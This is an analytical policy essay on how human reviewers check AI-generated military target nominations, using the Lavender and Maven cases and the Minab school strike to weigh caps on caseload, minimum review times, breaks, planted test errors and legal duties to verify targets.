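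The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender was, but both could be partly right about the checks, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure reduce it to 20 seconds. The military's statement gave no minimum time for the examination. Logs of when each officer opened and closed each file would help settle this. Without them, the account of 20-second checks rests on anonymous officers, who may have described the worst weeks of the war or the habits of one unit.

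If the officer's figures are accurate, fatigue from a long list was not his main problem. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, about as long as an airport screener's session. A two-hour limit at the desk or a cap of 60 names a day would have changed nothing. At an error rate of 10%, those 60 names would have included about six people the software had wrongly marked.

A minimum review time would have ruled out the 20-second approval, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself. If the officer checked only the target's sex, a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant would have passed, however long the check took. To catch the error, the officer would have had to examine the evidence linking the man to the group and have the authority to reject the nomination if that evidence was weak.

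According to +972 Magazine, the officers' superiors had also relaxed the criteria for whom the army could kill in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike. Even a rested reviewer who applied the new standard carefully would have approved strikes that the earlier standard would have ruled out.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published their questions.

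The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In July, members of Congress demanded the results of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

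Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In July, Just Security noted reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, but said nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an error by AI. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributes the phrase in its title to the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and reports that American officials knew within hours that their forces were responsible. PressTV belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, so its version needs confirmation from the inquiry itself.

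The companies have said little to settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* report of September 2026. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

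Each of the causes in the press reports could occur without a tired reviewer. An alert analyst with an old picture of a site can approve the site in good faith, and a well-rested commander can override a warning. Fatigue from weeks of continuous operations is also less likely because the strike came on the first day, though staff may have worked long hours to prepare for it.

Haste is harder to rule out. If someone had a warning about old intelligence but only a minute to deal with it, more time might have prevented the strike. Investigators would need to know when the reviewers last checked the site, how many other targets they handled that day, how long they had been on duty and who saw the warning. Until the Pentagon publishes such details, Minab is evidence that the checks failed, but not that limits on hours or caseload would have made them work.

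### Doubts about human approval

The official position is that humans make the final decisions on strikes, an assurance from Cooper included in the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Critics doubt that this approval is much of a check, though few dispute that somebody approves each strike.

On 16 September 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or the software companies. The warning deserves attention,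 but the hearing had no witness from a target approval cell, so it could not establish how long reviewers there take or how tired they get.

Brennan, a serving officer, raises a similar concern, although she regards the speed of the Iran campaign as an operational advantage. She argues in her Washington Institute article that analysts must know when to question the software's recommendations. That depends on training and experience as well as rest. A new analyst who has never seen the system make a mistake may not know what to look for, even at the start of a shift.

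*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigates the software's early years for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. It reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. The increase could have come from the software, from more strikes or from looser rules about whom to attack.

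Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim. The software may have detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander had to judge separately, in the middle of a raid, whether its passengers were a threat. A limit on cases per shift would not have given him more time to decide.

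### Which limits exist now

The rules that Tollast and colleagues describe set out who may approve a target, which places are off limits and how much risk to civilians a commander may accept. They set no limits on approvals per person, minutes per case or hours in the cell. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't specify how long that should take. The US Air Force's crew rest rules apply to aircrew on flights, so they protect the pilot who drops the bomb but not the analyst who works on the target.

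Armed forces may well limit reviewers' hours or caseloads in local or classified orders. Any headquarters that works around the clock needs shifts, and a sensible commander will relieve an exhausted analyst. But outsiders cannot easily assess an unpublished rule, and a commander who can set one alone can also suspend it when many targets are waiting for review.

In May and June 2026, US senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security found that nearly all of them require some form of human control, but that they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. It also asked whether someone who must validate hundreds of recommendations on a tight schedule can exercise independent judgement at all.

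Some of the bills would make that question easier to answer. One, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the performance of the people who use it, and in which roles the effects matter most. Another, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for further review. This would help with difficult cases but add to the reviewers' workload unless the cell got more staff.

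The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks involving a covered system. It would also require records of the data behind each target, the logic of the decision and the human operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. If those records included times, an investigator could work out how long each approval took and whether approvals got faster towards the end of a shift.

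NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported during the Iran war that the leaders of the House committee that oversees the armed forces did not have a clear understanding of how the military was using AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. A military that cannot tell whether software proposed a target is unlikely to know how long a reviewer spent checking it.

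## What would carry over to target approval, with a worked schedule

No public records show how long reviewers spend on each nomination, so any limits on their work have to start from civilian rules. How well those rules would transfer depends on how similar the jobs are, and target approval resembles a different civilian job in almost every column of this table.

| Work | What the rule counts | What sets the pace | How common bad cases are | Whether errors come to light | What waiting costs | Evidence for the limit |
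|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Time at a position, hours on duty | The traffic | Very rare | Usually, and fast | Aircraft in the air can't wait | Good on sleep, contradictory on time at the position |
| Airline flying | Hours on duty, by start time and number of flights | The timetable | Very rare | Usually | A late or cancelled flight | Accident records support a limit, but not an exact one |
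| Airport X-ray | Minutes of image review | The queue | Bombs almost never, liquids often | Seldom, apart from tests | A longer queue | Little decline in field studies, except at a fast pace |
| Cervical slides | Slides a day and average speed | The reader and the employer | About 7% of slides in one trial | Sometimes, years later | A later result | Expert consensus and a few small experiments |
| Mammograms (England) | No cap, but a minimum of 5,000 women a year | The reader | About 8 cancers per 1,000 women | Often, within three years | A later result | Very large studies, with little or no decline |
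| Target approval | Who may approve, and how much civilian harm they may accept | The operation and the software | Unknown; 10% in one disputed account | Often never | Nothing, or the loss of the target | None from approval cells themselves |

Rest requirements transfer most easily, because sleep loss impairs people whatever the task. Exact limits on time at the desk transfer badly. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' schedules, says that findings on how long people can work without a break appear contradictory, possibly because the studies looked at different kinds of work. It also quotes Folkard and colleagues, who found that fatigue and accident risk can follow different trends as working hours change. A schedule that leaves reviewers feeling fresher may therefore not make them more accurate.

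A breast screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, so it can check whether its readers are working too fast. A target approval cell may never learn that it approved the wrong person, especially if the military doesn't accept survivors' accounts of who died. If the cell reduces its workload only after confirmed mistakes, the reduction could come very late.

### Drift towards approval

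English mammogram readers recalled fewer women as a session went on. They already cleared more than 95 in every 100 at the start, so they gave their usual answer even more often as they settled into the work. Similarly, airport screeners sent fewer bags to be searched as their sessions went on.

If reviewers in a cell that approves most nominations drifted toward the usual answer, as the mammogram readers did, they would object less often as the shift went on. In mammography that drift mostly meant fewer unnecessary tests, but in target approval it would let more wrong strikes through. The reviewer in the earlier example, who came to want more evidence before objecting, went from missing two bad nominations in ten to missing four. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were bad, that reviewer would wrongly approve 40 instead of 20.

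This is an inference from studies of hospitals and airports, not of target approval. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for other tasks. Reviewers could also drift the other way, toward rejecting valid targets, if their cell rejects most of what the software proposes or if they expect more blame for civilian deaths than for missed targets.

Patent examination is a closer comparison in one respect, because approval is the default there too. An American examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse an application must grant it. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used records of 1.4 million applications to follow examiners through promotions that cut their time per application. Over the full range of grades in the study, that time roughly halves, falling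 from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for applications on artificial intelligence. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that halving the time raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also objected less often that an idea was obvious, an objection that takes time because it usually has to be pieced together from several documents. A hurried target reviewer might likewise notice one record that contradicts a nomination but skip comparing phone data, property records and recent images.

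More grants don't prove more mistakes, but owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less. Some, but not all, of the promotions also brought lighter supervision. The study is good evidence that lack of time pushes reviewers towards the default, but it does not show what happens to them over a shift.

Some evidence also counts against a strong pull towards whatever the software recommends. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for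 members of the public of similar age and education. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Training may explain the gap, although the researchers could not show that it did. They also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials. This figure may overstate the cadets' distrust, because it is a share of nearly all the easier trials with AI advice and so seems to include cadets who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

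The cadets classified only ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about tired reviewers. They also formed their own judgements before they saw the advice, whereas a target reviewer starts from a nomination that the software may have proposed. A cell could copy the cadets' procedure by hiding the software's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement of the evidence.

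It could also make approving a strike take more effort than not approving it. The reviewer would have to write down which evidence identifies the target and when someone last checked it, and a nomination without that entry would lapse. A reviewer who did the least work possible would then not approve the strike.

### A schedule for 1,000 nominations

Suppose a cell receives 1,000 nominations in a day, about the number of targets American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. Reviewers work eight-hour shifts, alternating 90 minutes on and 30 minutes off. Each shift has four such cycles, so a reviewer has 4 × 90 = 360 minutes for review, enough for 36 cases at ten minutes each.

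The cell therefore needs 28 reviewer-shifts (1,000 / 36 = 27.8, rounded up), where a reviewer-shift is one person working one shift. If two people review each nomination independently, it needs 56.

At 20 seconds a case, one reviewer could clear all 1,000 nominations in 333 minutes of review, or under six hours, while taking every scheduled break.

An Israeli officer described a pace of 20 seconds per review to +972 Magazine and Local Call. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Whatever happened in Gaza, a schedule with generous breaks would not by itself prevent 20-second reviews.

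The next table shows how many reviewer-shifts 1,000 nominations need at different speeds.

| Time per case | One reviewer, with breaks | One reviewer, no breaks | Two reviewers, with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 72 seconds | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 11 | 28 |
| 10 minutes | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| 30 minutes | 84 | 63 | 167 |

Abolishing every break would save seven of the 28 reviewer-shifts. If the cell kept all 28 people, each nomination would get 13.4 minutes rather than ten. Almost all the extra staff are needed because reviewers spend ten minutes on each nomination instead of 20 seconds, which is 30 times as long.

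Most of the benefit probably comes from the extra time per case, too. Professional screeners who took breaks during an hour of X-ray images detected no more than those who worked straight through, whereas halving patent examiners' time changed a substantial share of their decisions. Patents and X-rays are very different from air strikes, so these findings don't prove that breaks are useless, but they are a reason to test time per case first.

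The 72-second row is based on a US Army goal for targeting speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders now hope that units can make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. At ten minutes per decision, the same hour's decisions would take 167 people. The comparison with the Iraq cell measures efficiency, but not how many wrong nominations each cell let through.

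### What the schedule assumes

The ten-minute figure is illustrative and untested. It covers one reviewer's check of a finished file and excludes preparing the file, the lawyer's advice and any wait for new images. For comparison, Frakes and Wasserman report that patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The 90-minute figure comes from the British recommendation for controllers on early shifts, and nobody has tested it on target reviewers either.

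The schedule also treats all 1,000 nominations as new, although staff prepare many targets months ahead. Suppose 800 had a full review before the war and need only a three-minute check that nothing has changed, while the other 200 still need ten minutes each. The total falls from 10,000 minutes to 4,400, and the cell needs 13 reviewer-shifts instead of 28. The shorter check is safe only if it includes a look at recent intelligence. Quickly confirming an old file without that look would repeat the failure that press reports describe at Minab.

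Volume matters as much as preparation. A former Israeli chief of staff, cited by Tech Brew, said that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, whereas Israel had previously produced about 50 a year. At ten minutes each, three reviewers could check a day's output. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, which would require ten reviewers, plus more for the nominations they rejected. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), language models have raised the number of targets Maven can process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. Human review of all 5,000 would take 139 reviewer-shifts, or 278 with two reviewers per case. Manson also warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

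Nominations may not arrive evenly. If 28 reviewer-shifts are spread evenly over three shifts, about ten people are at work at any time, but if half the nominations arrive during one shift, that shift needs 14. People also need days off. Under the formula the CAA suggests for controllers, a cell that needs 28 reviewers every day must employ 42 if each person is away 120 days a year. The cell might cancel leave during a short campaign, but then the same people would be working when they were most tired.

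### Designing the limits

A per-shift cap should count every nomination a reviewer decides, including rejections. Rejections also take time, and if only approvals counted, a reviewer near the cap would have a reason to reject good nominations.

A caseload cap should also give difficult cases more weight. The US patent office adjusts examiners' time for the technologies an application covers, the number of claims, the length of the description and the pages of supporting documents. A targeting cell could count a three-minute recheck as 0.3, an ordinary new nomination as 1 and a site surrounded by homes as 3. With a cap of 36, a reviewer might do 20 rechecks, 15 ordinary cases and five difficult ones.

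Staff should set the weight from the contents of the file before the review starts. Otherwise a hurried reviewer could lower the weight by reading less of the file, as readers can with cervical slides. A target reviewer who finds an unexpected problem should be able to raise the weight, and the cell should check whether reviewers ever do this. The patent office gives senior examiners less time per application. Given how their decisions changed, a cell should not assume that experienced reviewers can safely work twice as fast.

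A cap does not stop someone from rushing, so the cell also needs a minimum review time. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik suggests at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, which is far too short for this purpose. She bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, who need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of their surroundings and benefit from up to about seven. Her minimum would apply to attacks on people, vehicles and ships, but not to defences against incoming rockets, and commanders could waive it.

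Five seconds might give a weapon's operator time to notice an obvious mistake, but it can't replace a review of the evidence. Viteznik calls it a minimum to which commanders could add. At five seconds a case, a reviewer could approve 4,320 nominations in 360 minutes. A sensible minimum for a cell would be the time a competent reviewer needs to open each source and compare its date and content with the nomination. Trials could establish that time for each kind of target.

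A reviewer should take a break after 90 minutes at most, but could stop any time before that after finishing the open file. Most of the evidence in favour of long sessions comes from people who were free to take breaks early. With 90 minutes on and 30 off, four people can keep three desks staffed, but an early break leaves a desk empty unless a fifth person is free to take over. Reviewers should not help with other approvals during a break.

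Case order can be random only among nominations of similar urgency. The cell might sort nominations into those due within an hour, those due by the end of the day and those that can wait longer, then shuffle each group. If the software instead listed them from highest to lowest confidence, reviewers would reach the doubtful ones after a long run of easy approvals. Shuffling wouldn't reduce a reviewer's errors, but it would keep those errors from falling repeatedly on the same district or type of target. Nominations in the same compound should stay together, because evidence on one may contradict evidence on another.

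If two people review each case, neither should see the other's decision before making their own. Having them review the cases in opposite orders would add little, judging by the English mammogram trial. Giving them different sources might help more, since two reviewers who read the same outdated record can make the same mistake. Instead of having two reviewers spend ten minutes each on a case, the cell could give one reviewer 20 minutes, and it isn't obvious which would catch more errors.

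All these limits should also cover the commander who approves the nominations, unlike the two-hour limit at Washington National, which left out the supervisor. If each approval takes a commander three minutes, a commander on the same schedule can decide 120 cases in a shift, so a thousand nominations would need nine commander-shifts. If a cell had 28 reviewer-shifts but only one commander, the reviewers would have enough time but the commander would have to rush.

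### When nominations exceed capacity

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, states the constraint as an inequality:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time each review takes at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. The paper argues that oversight becomes nominal once *V* × *L* persistently exceeds *C*. Fatigue can reduce *C* even when every reviewer is on duty.

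With ten reviewer-shifts a day, *C* is 3,600 minutes. At ten minutes a case, the cell can decide 360 nominations. If 1,000 arrive, it has to do something about the other 640.

**Letting nominations wait** suits prepared targets, but only during a short surge. If 1,000 nominations arrive every day, the backlog reaches 3,200 after five days, and a new nomination at the back of the queue would wait almost nine more days. By then its information may be out of date, so someone has to check it again, which adds to the work.

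The cell can **drop** the lowest-priority nominations, or let nominations lapse if nobody has reviewed them by a set time. Nobody is then killed in a strike because a reviewer ran out of time, but the force may lose useful targets. If software ranks the list, its ranking in effect determines which nominations a person sees, so reviewers should check a sample of the dropped ones.

**Adding staff** preserves both speed and scrutiny, but the force has to train people before the surge. People who can recognise a weak nomination and have the authority to stop it are probably much scarcer than people with access to the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, so access is unlikely to be the obstacle.

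A commander may waive the usual review time after deciding that an attack under way justifies shorter reviews. The waiver should name the nominations it covers, the new review time and the hour it expires. Otherwise the cell could still be using a waiver from the first day of a war on the thirty-eighth.

Without a rule, reviewers will probably speed up. Nobody has to approve or record the change, and the cell will appear to have kept pace.

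### Planted test cases

By planting errors, a cell could measure how often reviewers approve a nomination that is certainly wrong, which it can't learn from its ordinary records. It could compare that rate between the first and last 90 minutes of a shift, or between ten-minute and five-minute reviews. Reviewers would also get feedback, which Riz à Porta and colleagues link to higher motivation and better performance.

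Suppose the cell adds 50 planted errors a day to its 1,000 nominations. Each reviewer would see fewer than two a shift, so it would take nearly 60 shifts to collect the 100 results that gave airports a rough measure of one screener. The cell as a whole would have 1,500 results in 30 days, or 375 for each quarter of the shift, enough to show a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%. Reviewing the extra cases would take about two reviewer-shifts a day.

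A planted nomination in a live system could lead to a real attack. Airports handle the equivalent risk well. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff in the trial of longer screening sessions rescreened every bag that had shown a fictional threat. But target reviewers can't repeat a check after a missile has landed.

Tests have been mistaken for real events in military systems before. On 9 November 1979, test data entered the operational American missile warning system by mistake, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, published by the National Security Archive, recounts how the report of a Soviet attack woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. He was about to call President Carter when the report turned out to be false.

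Software could block planted nominations from reaching the crews who carry out attacks. But it would need a label or a false location to identify them, and reviewers may learn to recognise that marker, as screeners noticed guns that seemed to float in the image. Reviewers who expect tests might also dismiss a real warning as a test. It would be safer to begin on a separate system, using old nominations whose errors investigators have established. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to include.

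### A trial in an exercise

The US Army already has a suitable setting for a trial in Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Soldiers practise the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software and the soldiers tried it in the next exercise. Commanders judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets. A trial would add a count of the wrong targets the unit approved.

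Each cell might have ten reviewers and a list of 500 practice nominations per shift. The organisers would plant 50 errors, such as a clinic recorded as a barracks, a man who shares a militant's name, or a vehicle that has since changed hands. They would then assign cells at random to four conditions:

| | Breaks as the supervisor allows | 30 minutes off after at most 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **No limit on pace** | Current practice | Breaks only |
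| **Average of ten minutes a case** | Time only | Both limits |

This design separates the effect of breaks from the effect of time, which a comparison of "limits" with "no limits" could not do. Some reviewers will take breaks early or ignore the schedule, but the analysis should still count them in their cell's assigned group, because moving them would undo the randomization.

With both limits, ten reviewers can decide only 360 of the 500 nominations in a shift, so they would approve fewer wrong ones simply because they never reached the other 140. The organisers should report wrong approvals both in total and as a share of the planted errors among the nominations that reviewers decided. They should also record how many good nominations reviewers rejected, how long each decision took and how many mobile targets moved away in the meantime.

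A plain count of wrong approvals gives the same weight to an error that would hit an empty shed as to one that would hit a full school. The strike at Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The organisers could therefore record how many civilians each planted error would have put at risk.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If reviewers wrongly approve 40% of planted errors at the usual pace and 25% with more time, each group would need about 150 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming every decision is independent. But people in one cell share habits and a commander, which makes their results more alike. The required number therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors that a cell decides and *ρ* measures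 how similar results are within a cell. A cell that decides 360 nominations would see about 36 planted errors. With *ρ* at 0.05, the factor is 2.75, so each group needs about 410 planted errors, or 12 cells.

That makes 24 cells, six in each of the four conditions. Six cells could take part in each exercise, and at one exercise every 90 days the trial would take about a year. Reusing cells, with a new list and a different condition each time, would reduce the number of people needed.

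The shifts should last the full eight hours, run for several days in a row and include nights, because a one-hour exercise would not measure accumulated tiredness. Reviewers would still know that nobody could die. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments than in the clinic, and the same may be true here. One error in ten is probably more than reviewers would expect in a real list, which could keep them unusually alert. Some cells should get lists with far fewer errors to see whether the results change.

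Before the trial, commanders should decide how many lost targets they would accept to prevent one wrong approval. Suppose the ten-minute rule prevented 15 wrong approvals for every 100 planted errors but let 30 mobile targets escape. An officer planning the defence of a city under missile attack might reject the rule for that reason, while one working through a list of empty depots would have little reason to.

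## Who could impose the limits, and the objections

The law of war already requires commanders to weigh lost targets against wrong approvals. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Reviewers in a target approval cell carry out part of that duty. Whether the law requires limits on their work depends largely on what "feasible" means.

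### What counts as feasible

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a precaution as feasible, and therefore compulsory, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians it would save. The burden might be slower operations, extra staff or more danger to the attacker's own troops. Most rules of war don't allow this calculation. For example, a state can't justify bombing civilian buildings on purpose by arguing that sparing them would be too great a burden.

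In one of Wolf's examples, a precaution halves the share of proposed targets that are really civilians. If that share was two in ten, the precaution removes 100 civilians from every 1,000 proposed targets. If it was one in 100, the precaution removes five. The law might therefore require the precaution for the first system but not for the second, even if it is equally burdensome for both. Wolf treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution to take. A force that has never measured it would struggle to show that more review time wasn't worthwhile.

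Wolf also mentions working conditions. A reviewer who checks whether a proposed target seems right can catch mistakes, but how many depends on the time available, the reviewer's training and working hours, and how understandable the software is. Fatigue could make a reviewer misjudge even a simple feature, such as whether the target is a man. Wolf's main subject is precautions in the software itself, and he does not suggest a number of hours or minutes for reviewers. His analysis supports treating limits on reviewers as a possible legal duty, but it does not support any particular limit.

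A force with too few reviewers could also make the software stricter. Wolf imagines a setting at which only one in 100 of the people flagged is a civilian, but the software misses half of the real targets. With 1,000 real targets, it would nominate about 505 people, five of them wrongly. Suppose a looser setting finds 800 of the real targets, but one in ten nominations is wrong, so it nominates about 889 people, 89 of them wrongly. At the pace in the worked schedule, the cell would need 25 reviewer-shifts to check the longer list, instead of 15 for the shorter one. Finding the 300 extra targets would therefore take ten more reviewer-shifts and put 84 more civilians at risk of being killed by mistake.

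Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol. But Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably also part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty and also covers civil wars. He cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual among his sources on the meaning of "feasible". American commanders therefore very probably have an equivalent duty, although states can dispute the details of a custom more easily than those of a written article.

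Commanders may reply that they had no time for a longer check. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, but argues that an attacker can't create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, but Wolf's comparison often leads to the same result. If a warehouse will still be there tomorrow, waiting a day to check it does little harm, even if headquarters wanted to hit many targets tonight. A missile launcher preparing to fire is different, because the enemy has set the deadline.

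### Rules a state could write for itself

A commander's order is the quickest way to impose a limit and could take effect on the next shift, but the next commander could cancel it just as quickly. Rules of engagement apply across a whole operation and, as Wolf points out, can include guidance on how forces identify targets. They could therefore require a second reviewer or a minimum review time. Armed forces usually keep both commanders' orders of this kind and rules of engagement secret.

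A policy for the whole department would be harder to drop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that a person could meet this requirement without manual control, by assessing an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for an urgent military need.

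The directive is about weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software that proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that selects targets as part of a weapon system. By June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar extension in its version of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions on using force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

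According to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability. The Pentagon could set a minimum review time under "human involvement" and require timed logs under "auditability", or it could meet both requirements with general language.

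The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force. None of these accounts mentions a limit on reviewers' hours, caseloads or time per case.

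The bill was still unfinished in the autumn. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final text could differ substantially from both committees' drafts.

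In a presidential memorandum on 5 June, the White House also told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum's aim to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and war, so an update could loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

### Proposals on pace

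Human Rights Watch comes closest to proposing a workload limit. It wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". Nobody could enforce this without a numerical limit, which would probably vary with the type of target and the quality of the file.

Legal reviews could supply a limit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, although states may disagree about whether it covers software that only gives advice. Human Rights Watch sees these reviews as a way to learn how a system will perform, and wants states to develop common good practice for them. Testers could give ordinary reviewers the software's output at the pace the force expects in war, including at the end of a night shift, and count the errors the reviewers miss. If reviewers needed eight minutes a case, the approval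 would cover only units that gave them at least that long. Without such a condition, lawyers might approve a system after a careful demonstration, and units might then give reviewers only one minute a case.

The advocacy group Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that these systems have so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation. Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium, so its standard on cognitive capacity is a condition for resuming use, not a substitute for a halt.

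### Who would check

Aviation limits work partly because several organisations can notice a breach. A target approval cell has far fewer outsiders watching it.

| | Civil aviation | Target approval cell |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A regulator, sometimes in agreement with a union | The armed force, or the cell's own commander |
| Who can complain for the staff | A union | Usually only officers in the same chain of command |
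| Who hears about exceptions | The regulator, for many of them | Nobody outside, unless a rule requires it |
| Who investigates a disaster | An independent board | Usually the armed force itself |
| Who can read the findings | The public | People with clearance, until the force releases them |

American law bars service members from joining a union that would bargain over their conditions of service. The public investigation record also differs. Within about a year of the Washington collision, the public could read how long the tower supervisor had been working, but nearly nine months after the Minab strike, it still had no such details about the strike's reviewers.

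Secrecy makes outside checks harder, but the Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional defence committees can see classified material. The Senate committee's bill would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

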